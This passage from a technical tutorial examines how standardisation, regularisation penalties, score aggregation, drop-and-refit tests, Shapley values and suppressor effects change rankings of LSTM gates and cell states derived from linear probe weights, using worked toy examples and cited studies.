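every set of weights for the old data has a counterpart for the new data that makes identical predictions and has identical errors. The least-squares solution therefore has the new weight $w_j/k$, and all its other weights stay the same. Adding a constant to a unit changes only the intercept.

This means that a raw weight partly reflects the unit's scale, which matters a great deal in an LSTM because gates and cell states have such different ranges. Take a forget-gate unit that stays close to 1 and a cell-state unit that varies widely:

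| Unit | Standard deviation | Raw weight | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| Cell state | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

The gate's raw weight is almost 17 times the cell state's, but after standardisation the cell state's weight is six times the gate's. The gate's raw weight is the effect of moving it from fully closed to fully open, a change of 50 standard deviations that may never happen in the recordings. A change of one standard deviation shifts the prediction by 0.10 for the gate and 0.60 for the cell state. In the toy cell that stores one bit, the raw weights of the separate probes on $c$ and $h$ during the wait differ by a factor of twenty, but both standardised weights are 1.

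The same reversal occurs in ordinary regression. In the scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a linear model predicts the logarithm of wages from survey data. Union membership has the largest raw coefficient, more than three times that of years of experience. Multiplying each coefficient by its variable's standard deviation makes the one for experience roughly ten times as large as the one for union membership.

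If the analyst standardises the inputs before fitting, the fitted weights are standardised weights, and dividing them by the standard deviations gives the raw ones. When the scaling is part of a longer chain of processing steps $F$, *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (Krell, 2015) gives a way to recover the raw weights, as long as each step is linear apart from a constant. The raw weight on input $j$ is $w_j = F(e_j) - F(0)$, where $e_j$ is a vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $0$ is a vector of zeros.

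Krell measures an input's influence by multiplying its weight by its variance, not its standard deviation. In the table above, that would give 0.002 for the gate and 1.2 for the cell state, a ratio of 600 instead of six. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives a result that is easier to interpret because it is in the target's units.

### A penalty on raw activations favours units with a large scale

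Standardising the units before the fit gives the same result as multiplying the weights by the standard deviations afterwards, unless the fit includes a penalty, in which case the results differ. To change the prediction by 0.1 per standard deviation, the gate unit needs a weight of 5 and the cell unit a weight of 0.05. Ridge regression penalises the squares of these weights, 25 and 0.0025, so the penalty for the same contribution is 10,000 times as large for the gate unit. Under the lasso, it is 100 times as large.

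For units that are uncorrelated with one another, ridge regression multiplies each least-squares weight by $\sigma_j^2/(\sigma_j^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma_j$ is the unit's standard deviation. Suppose now that the gate is really the more useful unit, with a standardised weight of 0.60 against 0.10 for the cell state:

| Fit | Gate, standardised weight | Cell state, standardised weight |
|---|---|---|
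| No penalty | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ridge on raw units, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Ridge on standardised units, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.59 | 0.10 |

In the middle row, the analyst multiplied the weights by the standard deviations after the fit, but the order is still wrong because the penalty had already removed 96% of the gate's weight. An analyst can make this mistake without choosing a penalty, since much of the common software for logistic regression applies a ridge penalty by default.

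Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, fitted the lasso to several real datasets, once after standardising and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value, and chose the penalty by cross-validation. In a dataset on chemical compounds called triazines, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardising all had coefficients of exactly zero under the other scaling. The paper also points out that standardising is equivalent to leaving the features unscaled and giving each its own penalty, $\lambda\sigma_j^2$ for ridge and $\lambda\sigma_j$ for the lasso.

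### Standardising inflates gates that hardly move

Standardising has its own drawback, because it gives almost constant gates the same variance as every other unit. The sampling error of a standardised weight doesn't depend on how much the unit originally varied, so a gate that moves by 0.0001 can get as large a weight by chance as one that moves between 0 and 1. Such small movements may also be only rounding error. If the analyst saves activations in 16-bit floating-point format, values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so smaller movements in an open gate are lost in rounding error, which standardising then magnifies.

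Larsson and Wallin derive a related result for the lasso with features that take only two values. As such a feature comes closer to being constant, the probability that the lasso gives it a non-zero weight after standardising approaches

$$
2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lambda_1}{\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}\right),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\lambda_1$ the penalty, $\sigma_\varepsilon$ the size of the noise and $n$ the number of recordings. The feature's true effect doesn't appear in the formula, so its selection is a matter of chance. Without scaling, the probability goes to zero.

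Many LSTM gates take values mostly near 0 or 1. Karpathy and colleagues called a gate saturated when it was below 0.1 or above 0.9, and found that gates in the upper layers of their networks were often saturated, while those in the first layer mostly took values in between. The problem is therefore likely to be worse in upper layers, and could account for part of any difference between layers.

Standardised weights are also small for units that matter only rarely. Suppose one forget gate closes at 1% of steps, such as the ends of sentences, and another is closed half the time. If fully closing either gate changes the prediction by 1, their raw weights are equal, but their standardised weights are 0.1 and 0.5, because those are the gates' standard deviations. These weights correctly show which gate accounts for more of the prediction on average, but an analyst who wants to know what happens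 at the ends of sentences should record those steps separately.

Another option is to divide by the range. Gates have a natural range of 1, so this leaves them unchanged and doesn't inflate those that vary little. But the cell state has no fixed range, and its observed range depends on a few extreme values and tends to grow with the number of recordings. The interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values, is less sensitive to extreme values, but it fails for switching gates because a gate that is fully open at 80% of steps has an interquartile range of zero.

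Another option is to probe the gates before the sigmoid, which separates values that saturation squeezes together. A forget gate of 0.999 retains a stored value about ten times as long as one of 0.99, yet the two differ by only 0.009. Before the sigmoid they are 6.9 and 4.6. But this also separates values whose difference hardly matters, such as 8 and 12, which both correspond to a gate that is open for almost any purpose.

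Before the nonlinearity, all three gates and the candidate are linear functions of $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$. A layer with 650 cells and 650 inputs therefore computes 2,600 values from 1,300. A joint probe on all 2,600 values has no unique least-squares solution, and it can't predict anything that a linear probe on $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ couldn't.

The simplest remedy is to leave out every unit whose standard deviation is below some threshold, such as 0.01 for gates, and standardise the rest. The analyst should set this variance floor before looking at any weights and list the units it removes. The probe can't be used to assess those units, but they may still be essential to the network, as the constant forget gate is in the toy cell. Standardising with a variance floor is a sensible default for most rankings of LSTM components, and a second ranking with range-scaled gates shows whether the result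 depends on that choice.

### Ridge, lasso and elastic net can disagree on the same data

If all units were standardised and uncorrelated, the choice of penalty would hardly affect the ranking. Ridge regression would shrink every weight by the same factor. The lasso would reduce the size of every weight by the same amount and set the small ones to zero, and neither would change the order of the remaining weights. So when penalties rank standardised units differently, the cause is correlation between the units.

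Let A and B be two standardised units with a correlation of 0.99, such as the cell state and hidden state of one cell while its output gate barely moves. Let C be a third unit, uncorrelated with both, and let the target be exactly $\text{A} + 0.7\,\text{C}$. The elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, is included in the comparison:

| Fit | A | B | C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
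| No penalty | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 | A |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 | A |
| Ridge, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.64 | C |
| Lasso, reduction of 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | A |
| Elastic net, both at 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.55 | C |

Ridge regression and the elastic net shift some of A's weight to B, which moves C to the top of the ranking. Increasing the ridge penalty alone is enough to reverse the order. All five fits explain more than 96% of the target's variance, so a small difference in accuracy doesn't show which ranking is right.

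Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, measured this disagreement in BERT, a Transformer language model with 768 units per layer. For each part of speech, they fitted logistic probes with the three penalties and compared the 10 to 50 top-ranked units. The lasso and elastic-net selections overlapped by up to 64%, while the ridge selection overlapped by at most 29% with any other method's selection. They set both the ridge and lasso penalties to 0.01, but the same value doesn't produce the same amount of shrinkage under each. Some of the gap may therefore come from the strength of the penalty rather than its type.

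The type of penalty also affects how concentrated a ranking looks. In a master's project at the University of Freiburg, Carvalho fitted a lasso-penalised logistic probe for sentiment to the 2,048 cell states of an LSTM trained on product reviews. One weight was far larger than the rest. The lasso tends to produce this kind of result, so the large weight alone is weak evidence that a single cell stores sentiment. This cell alone classified film reviews with 80% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the full probe, which is stronger evidence. No single weight stood out in Carvalho's lasso probe for adverbs, so the penalty doesn't produce one dominant weight for every target.

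A wide range of penalties often gives similar validation accuracy. In scikit-learn's wage example, a ridge model with almost no penalty and one with a cross-validated penalty predicted about equally well. But the coefficient for age was negative in the first model and positive in the second, because age and experience are strongly correlated.

*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) therefore chooses its elastic-net penalties by a criterion that rewards a large accuracy gap between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked units and subtracts the accuracy lost to the penalty. This is reasonable, but it tunes the penalty to make the ranking look good, so any later test of the ranking needs fresh data. An easier precaution is to refit the probe at every penalty whose validation accuracy is close to the best and report only the units that rank high in every fit.

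### Several classes, and data the probe can separate perfectly

A probe for several classes gives each unit several weights, which the analyst has to combine before ranking the units. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* uses the mean absolute weight over the classes. *The Model's Tell* (2026) uses a small neural-network probe to detect attempts to make a language model leak its context. The paper scores each of the probe's inputs by multiplying the L2 norm of the input's first-layer weights by the input's standard deviation. It treats this score as descriptive, not as a measure of causal importance.

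Scores based on probe weights depend on how the software writes the model. *A powerful penalized multinomial logistic regression approach* describes two forms of a probe for $K$ classes. One has a weight vector for each class, and the other has $K-1$ vectors that each give the difference from a reference class. Both forms can make the same predictions. Suppose unit P has weights (1, 0, −1) for three classes and unit Q has (−0.7, −0.7, 1.4). With the third class as the reference, the mean absolute weights are 1.5 for P and 2.1 for Q. With the first class as the reference, they are 1.5 and 1.05, so the order reverses. Subtracting each unit's average weight over all the classes from its weights, with the reference class counted as zero, gives the same result for either form.

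Another problem is that logistic regression without a penalty has infinite best weights when the training data are perfectly separable. In the toy cell during the wait, $c = \pm 2$, and a logistic probe with weight $w$ has a loss of $\ln(1 + e^{-2w})$, which is 0.127 at $w = 1$ and 0.00005 at $w = 5$. Accuracy is 100% for any positive weight, but the loss keeps falling as $w$ grows, so the final size of the weight depends only on when the fitting stops.

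Probing data are often linearly separable because there are so many units. With 650 units and an intercept, a linear probe can separate 1,302 recordings about half the time, even when their labels are assigned by coin toss. The 1,000 training sentences that Giulianelli and colleagues used would almost always be separable at a single time step.

Weights from separate logistic probes are therefore not comparable, whether the probes are for different components or different classes. A ridge penalty makes the weights finite, but their size then depends on the penalty. Carvalho, who fitted one probe per part of speech, divided each probe's weights by the length of its weight vector before comparing the probes' outputs. This removes the arbitrary size, but a probe that barely works then has a weight vector of the same length as one that is nearly perfect, so each probe's held-out accuracy should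 be reported with its weights.

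## Combining unit weights into one score for each gate

A joint probe on one layer of a 650-cell LSTM has 3,900 weights, 650 for each of the layer's six components. To rank the components instead of the units, an analyst has to reduce each component's weights to a single number. There are several natural ways to do this, and they can put the components in different orders even when they use the same weights.

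### Six scores from the same weights

Let $w_1, \dots, w_m$ be the standardised weights of a component's $m$ units, and $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the standardised units. The component's contribution to the prediction is

$$
u = w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_m z_m,
$$

and the whole prediction is the sum of all the components' contributions plus a constant. If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the component's units, the variance of $u$ is $w^\top S w$. The usual candidates for a score are:

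| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{m}\sum w_j$ | Whether the prediction tends to rise or fall when all the units rise together |
| Mean absolute weight | $\frac{1}{m}\sum \lvert w_j\rvert$ | Reliance on a typical unit |
| Sum of absolute weights | $\sum \lvert w_j\rvert$ | The largest standard deviation $u$ could have, whatever the correlations |
| Euclidean norm | $\sqrt{\sum w_j^2}$ | The standard deviation of $u$ if the units were uncorrelated |
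| Maximum | $\max \lvert w_j\rvert$ | Reliance on the strongest unit |
| Standard deviation of the contribution | $\sqrt{w^\top S w}$ | How much the component actually moves the prediction |

The signed mean is close to useless for $g$, $c$ and $h$, because the sign of a cell's content is arbitrary. If we negate all the weights and the bias that produce one cell's candidate, and also every weight applied to its hidden state, the network's output stays exactly the same, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. But that cell's $g$, $c$ and $h$ change sign, and so do their probe weights. Gates can't be negated this way, so a positive mean weight on the forget gates does indicate that the prediction tends to rise when they open, though it doesn't show whether some units have the opposite effect.

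To see how much the choice matters, take two components of 100 uncorrelated units each. Component A has one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0, while component B has 100 weights of 0.05. The last column adds a pair of units that have a correlation of 0.9 and weights of +1 and −1:

| Score | A | B | Correlated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Mean absolute weight | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
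| Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Euclidean norm | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the contribution | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

B's mean absolute weight is five times A's, but the norm of A's weights is twice that of B's. Both rankings are valid, since the probe relies more on a typical unit of B, while A as a whole moves the prediction more.

The pair ranks first by norm and last by the standard deviation of its contribution. Its two units have a correlation of 0.9 and weights of opposite sign, so their contributions mostly cancel. The variance of the pair's contribution is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.9 = 0.2$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45. If both weights had been +1, the standard deviation would have been 1.95. The first five scores ignore correlations, and only one of them, the signed mean, would have changed.

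Very weak correlations can also change the order of A and B. If every pair of units in B has correlation $r$, the variance of B's contribution is $0.25 + 24.75\,r$. This equals A's variance at $r = 0.03$, and at $r = 0.1$ B's standard deviation is 1.65. Units within an LSTM component can easily be that correlated, so the norm is a poor substitute for $\sqrt{w^\top S w}$. The analyst can compute this quantity without forming $S$ by adding up the component's weighted units for each recording and taking the standard deviation of these sums across recordings.

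Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, use a closely related score. They add up the contributions of all the features in a group and average the absolute value of the sum. They call it "flawed" to sum each feature's average absolute contribution instead, because that ignores cancellation. In one of their simulations, the target was whether one of two highly correlated features exceeded the other, and the pair scored lower than either feature alone. The model used only those two features, so a group can have a low score even when it accounts for the entire prediction.

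When contributions have a bell-shaped distribution, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so the two scores give the same ranking. The scores differ for gates that rarely switch. The earlier gate that closes at 1% of steps has a standardised weight of 0.1 but an average absolute contribution of 0.02. For the gate that is closed half the time, both scores are 0.5.

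### The number of units

Adding 100 units with zero weight to a 100-unit component halves its mean absolute weight but does not change the sum, norm, maximum or standard deviation. This rarely matters within one LSTM layer, because every component has one unit per cell. It matters when a variance floor has removed most of one gate's units, when layers differ in width, or when the ranking includes the input $x_t$ for comparison.

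Some methods divide by the number of units on purpose. *GRASP* (2026), a feature-selection method for patient data, scores a group by the mean importance of its members. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) simulates a group of six features, two of which affect the target, and a group of two features, one of which does. All three effects are equally strong. The first group comes out about twice as important, but dividing each group's importance by its number of features puts the second group ahead. Dividing makes sense if each extra feature takes money or effort to collect. When ranking the gates of a trained network, it mostly lowers the scores of components with idle units.

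Real probes don't give idle units a weight of exactly zero, though, unless they use a lasso penalty. If each idle unit gets a random weight with standard error $s$, the component's mean absolute weight is about $0.8s$ however many units it has, while the sum grows in proportion to $m$, the norm grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, and the maximum grows slowly. In the earlier example of a coin-toss target with 650 units and 2,000 recordings, the sum of absolute weights would be about 14 and the contribution's standard deviation about 0.69, compared with 1 for the target, even though the units carry no information about the target.

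Bosschieter and colleagues say an advantage of their score is that it hardly changes when random noise is added to a group. This is true in their simulations, which have a million samples and two features, but not for a probe with one unit for every three recordings.

### What averaging a gate's activations can hide

Analysts also average the activations, for example by plotting a layer's mean forget gate over time. Foo and Chang's study of simulated series is the most detailed test of this practice. Their target was the typical size of a forecast revision, and they originally proposed that the forget gate approximately equals the ratio of the target's current value to its previous one. If so, any trained LSTM would supply an estimate without extra work.

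They trained 18 networks to predict the next value: LSTMs and GRUs with 32 units, on three kinds of series, at three settings for the strength of the recurrent weights. In one kind of series the target is constant, so nothing can correlate with it. The other two, a hidden Markov model and a regime-switching autoregression, switch between hidden states. In the first, the state sets the level of the series, and in the second, it sets how strongly each value depends on the previous one. The networks did learn to predict the series, with errors of 57 to 64% of the variance.

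The average gate failed in both forms of the test. Its rank correlation with the ratio of successive target values ranged from −0.04 to 0.07 over the 12 networks with a varying target, and its correlation with the target itself from −0.13 to 0.22. Foo and Chang then took one network for each combination of architecture and series, and looked at the gate's units one by one and all together. They fitted the joint probe on half of the test sequences and scored it on the other half:

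| Series and network | Average gate | Best single unit | Probe on all 32 units | Variance explained by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov, LSTM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 47% |
| Hidden Markov, GRU | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 57% |
| Regime-switching, LSTM | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 89% |
| Regime-switching, GRU | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.86 | 86% |

The first and third columns of figures are rank correlations with the target, and the second is the absolute value of the correlation. Only one network has a single unit that tracks the target usefully, and even there the joint probe does far better. Overfitting can't explain the gap, because the probe's 33 parameters were fitted to about 27,000 recordings and tested on separate sequences. For the hidden Markov series, the probe put the target's values in almost the right order but explained only about half of their variance, which suggests that the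 relationship is monotonic but not linear.

The average over a gate's units barely changes. In the first network, it has a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.20 for a typical unit. If the 32 units varied independently, the average would have a standard deviation of $0.20/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.035$. It is lower than that, so on balance the units move in opposite directions. The same is true of both GRUs, but not of the LSTM on the regime-switching series.

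Foo and Chang averaged activations rather than probe weights, but both averages can hide information when units respond to the target in opposite directions. Averaging the activations is equivalent to using a probe with every weight fixed at 1/32. Suppose 16 units rise with the target and the other 16 fall by the same amount. The average activation then stays constant, and a ridge probe that gives the first group positive weights and the second group equal negative ones has a signed mean weight of zero. Taking absolute values fixes this for the weights but not for the activations, because gate values are already positive and the information is lost once they are added together. A flat average gate or a signed mean weight near zero is therefore not evidence that a component lacks information.

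The study covers only the forget gate, so it doesn't show how that gate would rank against other components. The previous hidden state or the current input might predict the target as well or better.

### Averaging over folds, time steps and classes

If several probes are fitted to the same network, an analyst can average their weights unit by unit, because unit 17 is the same unit in every fit. With cross-validation folds, it is better to average the signed weights before taking absolute values. A unit with weights of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 0 over five folds then scores 0, which is fair for a weight that is all noise. Taking absolute values first would give it 0.08. The spread over folds understates the uncertainty, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their recordings.

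Time steps require the opposite order, which is to compute each component's score at each step, using that step's own covariance matrix, and then average the scores. If a unit's weight is +1 before an intervening noun and −1 after it, the probe relies on the unit at both steps, but the average of the signed weights is zero. Averaging the scores can still mislead. In the toy cell, the output gate has its effect at a single step, so averaging over a long wait would make it look unimportant. Plotting each component's score against time avoids this problem.

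With several classes, each component makes one contribution per class. A reasonable overall score is the root mean square of these contributions' standard deviations, after centring the weights across classes so that the choice of reference class has no effect. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) combines classes differently to rank single units. For each class, it selects the fewest units that make up a given share of the total absolute weight, then raises the share step by step and adds the new units to the ranking. For the components above, this procedure would reach half of A's total with one unit and half of B's with 50. The number of units needed to reach a given share therefore reflects how concentrated the weights are, and a class whose weights are spread thinly adds more units to the ranking.

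### Separately trained networks

Averaging unit by unit is not meaningful across LSTMs that started from different random weights, because the numbering of the cells is arbitrary. Unit 17 of one has no special connection to unit 17 of another. *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) lists what must be reordered together to renumber an LSTM's cells without changing what it computes: the rows of all eight weight matrices, the biases, and the columns of the four matrices that multiply the previous hidden state. The input weights of any later layer must be reordered to match. A layer of 650 cells can be numbered in $650!$ ways, which is a 1,548-digit number.

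Suppose ten networks each rely on one cell-state unit with a weight of 1, and that unit has a different index in each network. The average of the ten weight vectors has ten weights of 0.1, so its norm is 0.32 and its maximum is 0.1, although both are 1 in every network. Computing the component's score within each network and then averaging the ten scores gives the correct value of 1 for both, because none of the six scores depends on how the cells are numbered.

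An analyst who needs an average for each unit has to match the units first. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) does this for feed-forward networks by comparing each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. LSTM units are harder to match, because renumbering the cells changes both the rows and the columns of the recurrent matrices. Wang, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Federated Learning with Matched Averaging*, note that matching on those matrices is NP-hard, and match on the input weights of all the gates instead. They also allow for units with no counterpart, since networks trained on different data may learn only partly overlapping features.

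The same issue arises with weights inside the network. In *Decoding Working Memory Load from EEG with LSTM Networks*, Goldstein, Hu and Ding (2019) trained 50-cell LSTMs to tell from 128 scalp electrodes whether a person was remembering two letters or six. For each electrode and each gate, they averaged the absolute input-to-gate weights over all cells and all five cross-validation folds. Each fold has its own trained network, but the cell numbering doesn't matter because the average includes every cell.

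Goldstein and colleagues compared networks trained on recordings in their true order with networks trained on shuffled time points. The forget gate's weights were generally larger in the networks trained on the true order, and the input gate's were generally larger in those trained on shuffled time points. They concluded that the forget gate learns information about sequence and the input gate information about spatial patterns. But these weights apply to the gates' inputs, whereas a probe's weights apply to their outputs. The input weights can be used to rank electrodes by their influence on a gate, but the input gate's larger weights don't show that it matters more for the classification, which also depends on what the gate does to the cell state.

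*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) counts large weights instead of averaging them. For each hidden unit of a word-level LSTM, it counts the weights into the input and forget gates that lie more than five standard deviations from the mean. Units that retained context for longer had more of these strong connections, and the result also held at thresholds of three and four standard deviations. Any count needs this check because the scores can change with the threshold. In the earlier example, B has 100 weights above 0.04 and none above 0.06, while A has one above each.

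### Dropping a component and refitting

Another kind of score is based on how much accuracy the probe loses without the component, not on the weights. The analyst removes all of the component's units, refits the probe on the rest, and compares the two probes' errors on held-out sequences. Au and colleagues call this leave-one-group-out importance. Leave-one-group-in importance is how much a probe with only that component improves on guessing. Training a separate probe on each component measures this.

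For least squares, both kinds of loss have an exact formula on the training data. If the analyst replaces component $k$ by its mean and keeps the old weights, the mean squared error rises by $w_k^\top S_k w_k$, the variance of the component's contribution. If the analyst refits, it rises by

$$
w_k^\top S_{k\mid\text{rest}}\, w_k,
$$

where $S_{k\mid\text{rest}}$ is the covariance of what is left of the component's units after predicting them linearly from all the others. The first loss measures the probe's reliance on the component, and the second measures what only that component can supply. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, draws a similar line for changes to a recurrent network itself: refitting the readout afterwards tests whether the information is still there, not whether the original output survives.

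The toy cell shows how far apart these scores can be. The target is again what the cell should emit, recorded at one waiting step and at recall, and the figures are percentages of the target's variance:

| Score | $o$ | $c$ | $h$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the component alone | 0 | 50 | 99 | 149 |
| Lost with the component at its mean, no refit | 0 | 3 | 128 | 131 |
| Lost with the component dropped, refit | 0 | 1 | 50 | 51 |

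Without a refit, fixing $h$ at its mean reduces the explained variance by more than 100%, so the probe does worse than always predicting the target's mean. After a refit, the probe uses the cell state instead and still explains half the variance. The joint probe explains all the variance, but none of the three rows adds up to 100%.

Drop-and-refit scores are least reliable when components duplicate each other. Au and colleagues simulated three groups of ten features, with the second group an almost exact copy of the first, and fitted a support vector machine, which is a more flexible model than a linear probe. Used alone, the first two groups each reduced the squared error by 3.93, and the third reduced it by 0.58. Dropping each group in turn and refitting gave scores of −0.01, 0.00 and 1.01, so the least informative group ranked first.

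An LSTM's components overlap heavily, so every component of an accurate joint probe can have a drop score near zero. Dropping related components together, such as all three gates or $c$ with $h$, gives a more informative comparison. Scores can also be negative, because removing 650 uninformative units reduces overfitting.

The refitted probe needs its own choice of penalty, or the comparison will partly measure how well the old penalty suits the smaller probe. Feghhi and colleagues point out that a single ridge penalty can also be biased against small sets of features, such as a five-dimensional $x_t$ beside 650 cell states. They used banded ridge regression, which gives each set its own penalty. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) describes an easy way to fit it by dividing each set by the square root of its penalty and then running ordinary ridge regression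 with a penalty of 1. Most of the computation goes into searching for the penalties. With the 18 penalties per set used in that paper, there are 324 combinations for two sets but 34 million for six components, so a full LSTM layer would need a random or stepwise search.

### Averaging over orders of removal

How much a component adds depends on which others the probe already has. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages over all the possibilities. The analyst imagines adding the components one at a time in every possible order, and credits each with its average improvement to the fit. If $R^2(A)$ is the share of variance that a probe on the set of components $A$ explains, and there are $p$ components, the score of component $k$ is

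$$
\phi_k = \sum_{A \not\ni k} \frac{|A|!\,(p-|A|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[R^2(A \cup \{k\}) - R^2(A)\bigr].
$$

For the toy cell, $c$ adds 50 percentage points if it comes before $h$ and 1 if it comes after, an average of 26. The hidden state $h$ adds 99 if it comes before $c$ and 50 if it comes after, an average of 74. The output gate adds nothing in any order. These scores add up to 100%, as Shapley values always do when the full probe explains everything.

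Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace this use of averaging in regression to a 1980 textbook method that others later rediscovered under several names. One reason it attracted little attention at first was the amount of computation, since $p$ predictors require $2^p$ fits. That is impossible for the 3,900 units of a layer, but its six components require only 64 fits, including the one with no components. A two-layer network with twelve components requires 4,096 fits, unless we average over a random sample of orders instead.

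For logistic probes, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a measure of fit that reduces to McFadden's index when the target is yes or no. This index is one minus the ratio of the probe's cross-entropy to the cross-entropy of always predicting the base rate. Like $R^2$, it is 0 for a probe with no predictors and at most 1, so the scores can be read as shares. Acemoglu and colleagues also require that adding a predictor never makes the fit worse, but this can fail on held-out data, where a component that mainly adds noise may get a negative share.

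Shapley values reduce the problem of duplicates but don't remove it. In simulations for *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), most drop-and-refit scores underestimated the importance of correlated features. The Shapley value did better in a linear model, but not in every simulation.

It also gives credit to components that the joint probe ignores. When the toy cell's target is the stored bit, the joint probe puts no weight on $h$, but $h$ still gets a 30% share because it explains 61% of the variance when it is added before $c$. The shares also depend on which components the analyst includes. At a waiting step, $c$ and $h$ each determine the bit completely, so each gets 50%. If the analyst also includes $\tanh(c)$, each of the three gets a third, so the share for $h$ falls even though the network hasn't changed.

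## Why a large weight can carry no information and a small weight can carry much

Any score built from probe weights shares their weaknesses. A joint probe can give a suppressor a large weight even though the suppressor carries no information about the target on its own. It can also give a near-zero weight to a redundant unit that completely determines the target. Both problems can occur even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

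### A gate that only cancels noise

Suppose the target $y$ is +1 or −1 equally often. A cell-state unit equals $y + n$, where $n$ is everything else that moves the cell, such as the position in the sentence, and has mean zero and variance $v$. A gate unit follows $n$ alone. Real gates stay between 0 and 1, but shifting and rescaling the gate doesn't change its standardised weight, so we can treat it as equal to $n$. If $n$ is independent of $y$, then

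$$
\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1+v & v\\ v & v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}s = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The probe subtracts the gate from the cell, which leaves exactly $y$. The gate's raw weight is as large as the cell's, although a probe on the gate alone would do no better than chance. With $v = 4$, the cell alone explains 20% of the target's variance, and adding the gate raises this to 100%. The standardised weights are 2.24 for the cell and −2.00 for the gate.

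*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the same example for brain recordings, where one sensor picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. In the paper's second example, two classes differ only in the first channel, yet the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

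After standardising, though, the second channel's weight would be less than half the first's. This holds in general for two units. If their correlation is $\rho$ and only the first is correlated with the target, their standardised weights are in the ratio $1 : -\rho$, so the suppressor can't come first. With more units it can. Suppose ten cell units each equal $y + n$ plus some noise of their own with variance 1, and one gate unit again equals $n$, with $v = 4$:

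| Unit | Raw weight | Standardised weight | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten cell units | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Gate unit | −0.91 | −1.82 | 0 |

The probe spreads the signal's weight across the ten cells but uses the single gate to cancel the noise in all of them. The gate therefore ranks first, with a weight eight times the next largest. The probe explains 91% of the variance.

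### What an activation pattern shows

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the probe's output appears in each unit. For a probe with one output $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$, the pattern is

$$
a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y})} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x, \hat{y})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{y})}.
$$

Each entry is the slope from a regression of that unit on the probe's output. In the two-unit example the output is $y$ itself, with variance 1, so

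$$
a = \begin{pmatrix} 1+v & v\\ v & v \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The signal is in the cell, not the gate. A probe with several outputs has a weight matrix $W$, and its patterns are the columns of $\Sigma W \Sigma_{\hat{y}}^{-1}$, where $\Sigma_{\hat{y}}$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The inverse exists only if no output is a linear combination of the others.

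For ordinary least squares, $\Sigma w = s$, so the pattern is proportional to each unit's covariance with the target, which an analyst could compute without fitting a probe. For ridge regression, $\Sigma w = s - \lambda w$, so the suppressor's entry in the pattern is not zero. With $v = 4$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the gate's entry is 9% of the cell's.

Haufe and colleagues tested activation patterns on simulated data with 64 channels, in which a signal and a stronger distractor overlapped in some places. Across 100 datasets, the weights of an unpenalised probe had an average correlation of 0.44 with the true signal pattern. L1 and L2 penalties raised this to 0.65 and 0.76, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the probes gave large weights to one region that contained only the distractor. These weights were stable across datasets, so a weight that stays the same in every refit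 can still belong to a suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues concluded that penalties can't make weights interpretable, but *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* (2016) argues that this holds only if the analyst chooses the penalty by accuracy alone. In its toy data, the true source was sparse but the most accurate model was not. A criterion that considered more than accuracy favoured the sparse model.

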